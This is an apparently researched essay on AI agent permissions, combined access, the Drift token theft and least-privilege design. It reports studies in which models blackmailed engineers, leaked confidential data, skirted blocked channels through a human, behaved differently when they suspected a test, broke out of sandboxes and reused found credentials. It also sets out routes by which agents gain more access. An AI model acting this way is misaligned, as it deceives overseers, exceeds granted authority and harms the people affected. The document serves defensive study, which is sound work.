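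Anthropic then ran the test on 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported the results for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

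One objection is that few real inboxes contain both a secret an agent could use for blackmail and news that the agent will be replaced, and few real agents have only two choices. Anthropic's researchers conceded much of this, writing that they had forced a binary choice between failure and harm and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. But they thought the similar behaviour of models from different companies pointed to a fundamental risk, and they noted that the models had arrived at blackmail through deliberate reasoning.

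*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fallen back on how AI characters behave in its training text. Models from other companies learned from much the same stories, so they could be expected to behave alike, and their similar results are weaker evidence than they seem. The high rates are therefore a poor forecast of behaviour in an ordinary office. But the mailbox gave the model both the secret and the means of using it, and a real agent with the same access could harm the engineer even if it sent the threat only because it was playing a part.

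These rates are now out of date. Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of agents using tools. Training on examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar scenarios cut the average rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well with far less data, and it carried over better to unfamiliar situations.

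A low score on the original test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed internal signs that it recognised a test.

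### What newer models did with email and Slack

Lynch and colleagues also put 2026 models into new simulations. In one, an agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 emailed 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. Later, when an investor asked a question, it drafted a reply that left out the payment, although it had read the files that showed it. In another run, the same model used Slack to send the lawyer facts from the founder's files, and it warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count both as failures and say the model should have refused to continue. A mistaken warning could seriously harm an innocent founder, and he could not unsend it.

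A second simulation tested whether an agent at an AI company would leak confidential safety results that it believed the company was misreporting. Across 13 models with 20 runs each, agents sent confidential information outside the company without authorisation in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models did so once each, and six never did. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never leaked could still have a true leak rate of up to about 16% in this scenario. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures, so the figures don't estimate how often agents leak in practice.

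The most telling run does not count as a leak under that measure. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but its permissions blocked the message. It could read a channel shared with other companies but not post in it. It could still write to colleagues, and it gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence, told her which outside routes were open to a human and helped her word an innocent-sounding question, which she posted. Blocking an agent's outgoing messages does not restrict what the people it can still talk to may send. Another AI system played the employee, so the run doesn't show that a real one would have gone along.

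## How permissions combine and reach many organisations at once

In the simulated leak, Claude Opus 4.5 and the junior employee could together do something the company had allowed neither of them to do. The permissions of several AI agents can combine in the same way, and a reviewer who checks each agent separately will probably miss the combination.

### Permissions that nobody approved together

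*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a single-agent version of this, which it calls semantic privilege escalation. The agent makes a series of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. The agent exploits no software flaw, so a system that checks one call at a time allows them all.

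Information can combine too. For example, an assistant might be allowed to read the staff directory and a table of salaries with the names removed. If the Leeds office has only one accountant, the assistant can work out what that accountant earns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a personal assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts, and infers relationships that no single source disclosed. It concludes that least privilege must cover whole workflows and the information agents derive from them, but it finds no settled method for doing this. This is difficult partly because people want assistants for their ability to combine sources.

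Combined permissions can cause problems even without an attacker. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes three agents that answer a question together. One retrieves one dataset, another retrieves a second, and the third writes the answer. Even if both retrievals are permitted, someone still has to decide whether the user may see the combination. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, argues that this problem would remain even if hostile instructions could never trick a model. Attackers can also exploit it. In one study that Tallam cites, an attack split a legitimate request into subtasks that were each harmless but together violated security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

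### A graph of who can act on what

A permission graph is a way to find such combinations. Each person, agent, file and account is a point. A "can act on" arrow runs from X to Y if X can change Y or determine what Y does. A "can grant" arrow runs from X to Y if X can give Y new permissions. Anything that a chain of arrows from X leads to is potentially within X's reach.

Suppose a manufacturer uses two agents. The records agent reads suppliers' emails and updates their addresses and bank details in a file, but it cannot pay anyone. The payments agent uses the bank details in that file to pay invoices a manager has approved, but it cannot edit the file. If the firm had only the records agent, no money would go to a wrong account until a person paid an invoice, and if it had only the payments agent, the money would go to genuine suppliers. Now suppose the firm has both, and an attacker poses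 as a supplier and emails the firm about a new bank account.

| From | Can act on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Records agent | The agent reads email from outside |
| Records agent | Supplier file | The agent may edit bank details |
| Supplier file | Payments agent | The agent pays the account listed in the file |
| Payments agent | The firm's bank account | The agent may pay approved invoices |

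Four arrows now connect the attacker to the firm's bank account. The payments agent never reads the attacker's email. It does its job correctly, since the invoice is real and the manager has approved the amount. If the firm pays this supplier $50,000 a week and takes three weeks to notice, it loses $150,000. The greatest loss the two agents can cause together is therefore much larger than the sum of what each could cause alone.

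Accountants have long given these two jobs to different people, a practice called separation of duties. It works partly because the second person may become suspicious. If a supplier of ten years changed banks the day before a large payment, a clerk might phone the supplier to check. Giving the jobs to two agents keeps them separate but loses this safeguard, unless someone builds in an equivalent check. Two agents that run on the same model may also overlook the same warning signs.

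"Can grant" arrows make the graph harder to search because using one creates new arrows. Suppose a third agent handles access requests and can give the records agent the right to make payments. A reviewer has to add that possible arrow, search again, and repeat until no new arrows appear. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could ever read file X requires this kind of search. The search always ends if the lists of identities and permissions are fixed. But Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no method can answer the question for every system in which programs may create new identities and objects. Some agents create sub-agents, so a firm that wants a reliable answer has to restrict how they do it.

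The number of combinations also grows quickly. A firm with 40 agents has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Reviews tend to fall behind as agents come to depend on one another. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The firm checks the agent's permissions only once, at installation, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity.

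### The theory of least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a procedure for reviewing all of a firm's agents together. The procedure examines what authority could arise when one identity's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence, whereas least privilege covers what a single identity can access.

The procedure starts by arranging the firm's resources in a tree, with the whole firm at depth 0, its main divisions at depth 1, their departments at depth 2, and so on. The distance between two different resources is

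d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains them both, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. Two resources in different main divisions have D = 0, so they are between 0.5 and 1 apart. Each further level they share divides the distance by four, if F stays the same.

Next, the procedure draws arrows between agents. An arrow from one agent to another requires that the first can write to something the second can read, or that the two can exchange messages. Their permissions must also be far enough apart. For agents that share a file, the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read must reach a threshold, θ, which the firm's security staff choose. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do, plus everything that the agents it reaches through the arrows can do.

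A firm satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans a distance greater than a chosen limit.
- The firm has explicitly authorised every arrow.
- No two agents meet a test for collusion.

Collusion in this sense requires no intent. It can arise when an agent that approves access influences the agent that will use it, or when an agent seeking access influences the one that decides. It also arises when one part of the firm influences another that policy requires to be kept separate from it.

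Parisel gives the example of an invented firm with ten agents, where θ is about 0.22 and the limit is 0.5. In one pair, the agent requesting a release writes the evidence that the approving agent reads. Both agents are well within the limit, at about 0.22, and reviewing each one's permissions separately might find nothing wrong. The procedure flags the pair because the requesting agent can influence the approval of its own request.

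However, with these settings the procedure would miss the manufacturer's two agents. If both worked only in the finance department, at depth 2 of the tree, no two of their resources could be more than 2 × 2^−5 = 0.0625 apart. That is below θ, so the graph would have no arrow between the agents and the collusion test would not consider them. The formula measures distance on an organisation chart, but payment fraud often needs only two roles that are close together on it. A lower θ would connect the two agents, but it would also connect many harmless pairs that happen to share a file.

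Parisel acknowledges several other limits. The model leaves out time, so it cannot represent the order of actions or a delay in revoking a permission. It also assigns a distance of zero between reading a resource and deleting it. The labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, physical safety or financial loss. People must enter the tree, the labels and the approval rules by hand and keep them accurate. The calculation takes little computing power, since it compares at most 3.9 million pairs of actions for 40 agents with 50 actions each. Parisel has not tested the procedure in a real firm and presents its results as configurations that deserve review, which seems the right way to use them.

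### What carries damage from one firm to many

The same kind of graph can extend beyond a single firm. The most dangerous points are those with arrows into many firms at once.

Suppose 700 firms each keep their own key, and each independently has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year. On average, seven firms lose a key each year, and there is almost no chance that 50 do. If one supplier holds all 700 keys and has a 1% chance each year of losing them all, the average is still seven a year, but about once a century all 700 firms lose their keys together. A specialist supplier may protect keys better than its customers would, which lowers the average, but the worst case is still the loss of every key.

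An identity provider is a company that handles logins for other firms. Employees sign in with the provider, and their firm's other services rely on the provider to confirm who they are. An intruder who controlled the login service might therefore be able to sign in as almost anyone at any of the provider's customers. In 2023 an intruder broke into the customer-support system of Okta, a large identity provider. They obtained files belonging to 134 customers and used login tokens from those files to take over sessions at five of the customers. The damage would probably have been far greater if the intruder had reached the login service.

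A software distribution channel lets a company run new code on its customers' machines. The malicious JavaScript packages of September 2025 spread this way. Such a channel can also cause harm without an attacker, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Agents add to the risk because some load new packages as they work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

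Finally, many firms may use the same agent product, with the same model and surrounding software and similar default permissions, so their agents' failures are not independent. A hidden instruction that works against one copy may work against thousands, and a bad update can change all of them overnight. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in a shared product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The main advantage of a shared product is that its maker can also fix every copy at once.

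Simultaneous failures are also harder to repair. If 10,000 firms use an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a database on any given day, and the failures are independent, about ten firms need help each day. But if a shared flaw makes every agent delete a database on the same morning, all 10,000 firms need the same few specialists at once. PocketOS got its data back because Railway's staff could work on its case. There is no well-documented example of an agent product causing serious damage at thousands of firms at once, so this argument rests mainly on how other shared software has failed.

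### The theft of Drift's tokens

The clearest case of concentrated access involving an AI product is the theft of OAuth tokens from Drift in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these businesses connected it to Salesforce, where companies store customer records, and some connected it to email. Salesloft's systems held the tokens for these connections.

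People stole the tokens, and the agent did not misbehave. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* says the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and that they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Nothing in its description suggests that they needed to trick the chatbot or even talk to it.

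*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including support cases and records of customers, users and sales opportunities. They then searched the data for other credentials, such as passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Each stolen support case could therefore add an arrow to the graph, from Salesforce to another system.

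Neither company's written statement gives the number of victims. The usual figure comes from Larsen, a Google analyst, who told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). This is not a count of confirmed thefts. Salesforce said that the attack affected a "small number of customers". Another Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

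Each customer's exposure depended heavily on what it had connected to Drift. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was unaffected but that one email account had been exposed through Drift's email connection. Both firms used the same product at the time of the same theft, so the comparison is good evidence that the scope of the permissions granted limits the damage.

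Salesloft and Google at first underestimated how far the theft reached. Salesloft said the theft had not affected customers without a Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

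Central control of the tokens also made the theft easier to stop. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and the thefts from Salesforce ended. But the response disrupted customers. Salesforce temporarily disconnected Salesloft's main product, although investigators had found no malicious activity there, and Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September.

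The case partly supports the claim that access matters more than sustained work. Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, more than four months before the first known thefts from Salesforce. Getting the tokens evidently took skill and patience, but once the thieves had them, they could use a simple script to repeat the same few queries at one company after another.

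Three months later, a similar breach occurred at Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach*. Gainsight had itself been a victim of the Drift theft, so the first breach may have led to the second, but Gainsight had not said how the intruders got its tokens.

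### How far this is from catastrophe

*The Loss of Control Playbook* offers a scale for judging how serious such events are. Stix and colleagues place events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting any process it has already started. They distinguish three degrees:

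- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually do so, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between the first two degrees at an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They chose the highest of the assessment's economic thresholds. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. An agent whose cyberattack did $500 million of damage to a water system would fall below their line, even though the assessment would have counted the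 attack as a national-level event.

They use the same estimate of economic loss for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios they studied rarely say how hard the harm would be to stop. Their graph therefore cannot show the difference between a very costly event that ends in an hour and a less costly one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that economic loss is an imperfect measure and invite better ones.

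The known cases are either far below the line or do not belong on the scale. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays a news report of a small one, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

| Case | Known harm | How it ended | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-booking assistant | One customer lost a place on a waiting list | The agent could not undo it | Deviation |
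| PocketOS deletion | Several days of disruption for car rental firms | Railway recovered the data | Deviation |
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh | Damage to one person's reputation | The operator stopped the agent after six more days | Deviation |
| Theft from aixbt's wallet | About $106,000 | Nobody could reverse the transfer | None, since a person caused it |
| Drift token theft | Data from hundreds of companies | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens | None, since people caused it |

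Drift comes closest in scale, but nobody has published its total cost. If all 700 organisations were victims, they would have had to lose an average of $2 million each to reach the $1.4 billion line. That seems high for firms that lost mainly business contacts and support records, but conceivable for one that had to replace exposed keys across its systems. An AI agent that misused the same store of tokens could have caused similar losses, though it would have been fairly easy to stop once someone noticed.

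Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their losses, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight were bounded and four ended in human extinction. The smallest estimated loss is more than 20 times the threshold, so the literature offers little information about the events that would first cross it.

Control of critical infrastructure is the most plausible grant to reach the second degree. In August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio, partly because of a software fault in an alarm system, spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. It cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. An agent with authority to switch off large parts of a regional grid could therefore cause a loss above the line with a few commands. So might an agent with the right to publish updates to millions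 of computers, administer a major cloud or identity provider, or operate the systems through which banks settle payments.

An event counts as bounded loss of control only if it causes a large loss and is also hard to contain. In 2003, operators were able to restore most of the power within about two days because they still controlled the grid. By contrast, in one scenario that Stix and colleagues class as bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and the AI system resists removal even after people take the machines offline. In the permission graph, "can act on" arrows largely determine how severe the damage is, while "can grant" arrows strongly affect how long it lasts. An agent that can switch off power and also change who may log in to the control room is more dangerous than two agents that each have one of these permissions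 and cannot influence each other.

Strict loss of control is much further away. Apart from authority over nuclear weapons, which Stix and colleagues would never give an AI system, it is hard to name an existing permission that would on its own put human extinction within reach. An agent would probably also need to gain much more access and overcome sustained human opposition.

Little is publicly known about how close any deployed agent is to the second degree. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but they do not say what permissions those agents have. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

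## Agents that obtain access they were not given

The advice never to give agents broad access assumes that an agent has only the access it was given. The main objection to the access argument is that a capable agent can obtain more by itself. A new employee who starts with only a building pass may collect keys, passwords and favours within a few months. If an agent can do the same, its skill and how long it can work matter most, and the access it was given is only a starting point.

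In the W(A, k) model, this is the case in which A contains a route to more permissions. The objection is that almost every real A belongs to this case, because an inventory lists only the permissions somebody meant to give. Suppose that r actions are enough to find and start using a credential that opens a set of permissions B. Then

W(A, k + r) ≥ W(B, k)

however small A looks in the inventory. An agent that works coherently for longer can manage a larger r, and it can also try again after a failure. On the 20-step route considered earlier, which works in about 12% of attempts, an agent that made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 73% of the time, if nobody stopped it.

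### Asking for more

The simplest way for an agent to obtain access it was not given is to ask the user. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, requests for missing credentials or other access made up about 12% of the times the agent stopped on its own. Such requests are usually appropriate, and a user waiting for a result has good reason to agree. But the user may paste in whatever key is at hand, which may give the agent access to much more than the task needs.

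Agents request more access more often when their initial permissions are narrow. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested software that predicts which permissions an office task needs and issues only those. In 21 of 100 test tasks, the software withheld at least one permission that the task required. In a real office, those tasks would fail or lead to a request for more access. If users kept granting these requests and never withdrew the permissions, the agent could end up with most of the access its owner had meant to withhold.

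Many online services give an account to anyone who signs up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that tried to register an account at a public software library during a hacking exercise. It needed an email address, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that worked.

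People can also refuse, as the GitHub maintainer in AISI's tests did. The employee who helped Claude Opus 4.5 was simulated, so there is little evidence on how often real people agree to an agent's improper requests.

### Credentials within reach

An agent may also come across a credential that someone left in a file, as the PocketOS agent did. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, in the AISI tests, reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible.

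Agents can find credentials without looking for them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, settings that often contain keys. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files that were open to it and leaked live passwords and tokens.

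The longer an agent works, the more likely it is to come across an exposed secret. Microsoft found exposed secrets in 23% of code repositories. At that rate, an agent that read ten unrelated repositories would have about a 93% chance of coming across at least one. The real chance of finding a useful secret is lower, because repositories at one company are not independent and some of the secrets would have expired or given little access.

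### Access that nobody knew about

An agent can have more access than intended because someone has set up its environment wrongly. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

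That is about one run in 23,500, but the review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds it to the count. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Neither company knew about the open connection until July, so for about six months any inventory of these agents' access would have been wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

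OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. The invented name of one target happened to match a real web address, and a model attacked the real site.

The AISI case was different because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. It intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but nobody had explicitly told them what they could and could not do on the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. This rate is far higher than in Anthropic's own review, perhaps partly because these agents knew they had internet access.

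The incidents with Irregular give the objection some support. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and one of them kept scanning until, after about 9,000 targets, it found a company it could get into. But once they had evidence that a target was real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, while a newer research model stopped. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, as Anthropic acknowledges, but they show that an agent that can take access doesn't always do so.

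### Breaking in

In a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's models reached outside systems that nobody had given them access to, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026).

Newer models may be less likely to take access they were not given. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec's (2026) Help Net Security report, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity work and rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, so a lack of skill does not explain its low rate. However, its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude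 models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### What withholding a credential achieves

One reply to the objection is Noyan's point that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons. His test suggests how much access an owner could withhold. He weighted each of 15 permissions from 1 to 3 according to its risk, so an agent holding all of them scored 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Issuing only the permissions that the software predicted each task would need removed 84.4%, although that figure includes permissions it withheld by mistake.

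These percentages don't answer the objection, because Noyan assumes that the agent stays within the permissions it was given. The kind of permission that remains also matters, because an agent might well find passwords, reset links and keys in databases, email and an internal wiki. At the setting he recommends, permissions to read those sources made up 58% of the cases in which the software granted something unnecessary.

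How much protection the owner gets from withholding a credential depends on where else it exists:

| Where the credential is | What withholding it from the agent achieves |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, because nobody has issued it | The agent cannot use it, though it might create one or exploit a flaw that makes it unnecessary |
| With someone else, where the agent cannot read it | The agent must persuade the holder or break in |
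| In a file, mailbox or web page that the agent can read | Very little, since the agent may need only a few more actions |

PocketOS was in the last position. If a company removes 84% of its agent's permissions but leaves an administrator's key in a settings file the agent can read, W hardly changes, except at very small k. The reply still works if the company moves the key or lets it expire, since an agent that finds a one-hour token the next day can't use it.

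An agent that gets into a system also usually depends on access that people there have granted to someone or something else. The agent that registered with the software library was persistent enough to publish a malicious package from its account, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these was a security company's scanner, and the agent used credentials it obtained from the scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure. If the scanner had held no useful credentials, the agent would have needed another way to get further.

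An agent that exploits a software flaw sometimes needs no credential. The permissions of the program it takes over still limit what it can do until it finds another flaw or credential. An owner therefore has to consider the permissions of every person and program the agent might reach, as well as the agent's own.

### How long a task agents can now complete

Estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete have risen quickly. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured could complete software tasks that take a person about five hours, with a 50% success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that month that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Faisal, by November the best models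 could do tasks that take about a working week.

These figures are uncertain, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of a 40-hour week could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is more reliable, as it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

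The kind of task also matters. Newsroom America reports that METR's update found models weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. But success at obtaining access is often easy to check, because a system either accepts a credential or rejects it. The technical part of the work therefore resembles the tasks on which AI is improving fastest, though persuading people and avoiding notice may require more judgement.

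A 50% success rate is also too strict a standard for this risk, because an agent that can try many times needs to succeed only once. In METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (H/t)^b, where H is the 50% time horizon. If b is 1, an agent has a 1 in 11 chance of completing a task ten times as long as its horizon, but 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 85% of the time. Many copies of an agent might therefore complete a route that is far too long for any one of them to complete reliably. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the task lengths METR has tested.

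### Why short jobs are often cheaper

Costs may keep many agents from working unsupervised for long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, so someone has to check the work, and people's time is expensive.

Suppose that checking each attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the job. With b = 1, the agent needs 1 + t/H attempts on average, so the checking takes

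0.2 × t × (1 + t/H)

hours. This exceeds t, the time a person would need, once the job is more than four times as long as the agent's horizon. With a 40-hour horizon, the limit is 160 hours, or about a month's work. If the agent is instead equally likely to fail in every hour of work, the limit is about 93 hours. Cheaper computing would not change either limit, because they count only people's time. A firm would do better to divide a long project into shorter jobs and check each one.

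This is a reason to expect many short, bounded deployments, but it is not a lasting safeguard. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the 160-hour limit will reach 640 hours in about seven months. The argument also fails where software can check the result cheaply, as with much coding, so firms can already afford longer runs there. Someone who wants an agent to break into systems also doesn't need to pay an expert to review every failure.

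Limiting each job to a few hours doesn't necessarily limit k either. An agent may leave behind a credential, an account or a set of notes that a later run can use, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the other agent's token. Unless someone removes these, the relevant k is the total number of actions across all the runs. A few hours is also plenty of time for an agent to complete a short route.

### How access and duration interact

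The length of the route depends mostly on access, and the agent's chance of completing it depends on skill, persistence and whether anyone notices. Suppose an agent keeps trying until it succeeds or someone detects a failed attempt and stops it. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and people detect a failed attempt with probability q, the chance that it eventually succeeds is

s / (s + (1 − s) × q)

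The table compares three cases, assuming that all steps and attempts are independent:

| Route and agent | Success in one attempt | Eventual success if people detect 5% of failures | Eventual success if people detect 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 90% success at each | 81% | 99% | 90% |
| 20 steps, 90% success at each | 12% | 73% | 22% |
| 20 steps, 99% success at each | 82% | 99% | 90% |

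A mediocre agent with a short route to access is about as likely to obtain it as an excellent agent with a long route. Leaving an administrator's key in a readable file can therefore raise the risk as much as a large improvement in the agent's reliability. Better detection helps a good deal against a mediocre agent with a long route, but much less in these two cases, where the first attempt usually succeeds.

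A narrow grant offers less protection as agents improve, if credentials and weak passwords remain within their reach. How long an agent can work matters most when a route to further access exists but takes a long time to complete. It matters little if every route is closed, or if someone has already given the agent an administrator's key. At the current rate of growth in the length of tasks agents can complete, owners who rely on a route being long will need to reconsider it every few months.

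## How access is narrowed, and what narrowing costs

Owners often cannot tell how many steps an agent would need to gain further access, but they control the access they give it directly. Under least privilege, a person or program has to work out a new set of permissions for each task. The agent cannot do its job if the set is too narrow, but a set that is too broad leaves it with unneeded authority that it could misuse by mistake or an attacker could exploit.

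### Five places to cut a grant

Suppose Maria tells an online shop's AI support agent that her $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. If the agent had an unrestricted key from the payment processor, it could refund any customer and charge any saved card. The shop can reduce this authority at five points.

Narrowing can start with the list of tools in the model's prompt. An agent handling a refund request needs only four: tools to look up the order, read the returns policy, issue the refund and reply. Leaving out the rest makes the model less likely to pick one by mistake, but a hidden tool may still work if the model outputs its name, so a separate check has to refuse the call. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) places this check in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which gives an isolated agent access only to the functions its task needs. In tests where planted instructions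 misled the model, it tried 2,095 calls to functions outside that set, and the kernel refused them all.

The shop can also control when the agent may use each tool. It might allow a refund only after the agent has looked up the order, and only once per conversation. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a similar sample rule for banking. The agent must first hold permission to check the balance, and its permission to send money then covers one call and expires after 30 seconds.

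Limits on a call's arguments do most to protect the money. The order must belong to the customer who logged in, and the refund must not exceed the $40 she paid and must go back to the card she used. Ordinary permissions rarely express such conditions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an OAuth scope for sending email does not specify the task, the recipient or any limit on the content. If the payment processor's key has no suitable limits either, the shop can put a small program between the agent and the processor. That program holds the key and checks each request, so the agent never has the key.

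The order lookup should return only what the agent needs, which is the item, the price, the date and any earlier refund. It should leave out Maria's address and her other orders so that the agent can't leak them.

Finally, the support agent might ask a sub-agent to check Maria's photograph of the kettle. The sub-agent needs the photograph and has no use for the refund tool. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao make this kind of narrowing automatic. When an agent passes on a permission, the action and the resource stay the same, and the new limits must satisfy

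b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where b is the number of calls allowed, e is the expiry time and d is the number of further hand-offs allowed. Because d must fall each time, every chain of sub-agents ends. The calls also have to come out of one shared total. If the support agent may issue one refund and gives that right to two sub-agents, Maria could receive $80 unless the software counts both refunds together.

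With all these limits in place, the agent can wrongly refund at most $40 in this conversation, but it can still write something false or harmful in its reply.

### Working out what a task needs

A developer can write rules for refunds by hand because refunds are much alike. For a general-purpose agent, software has to derive the permissions from each request.

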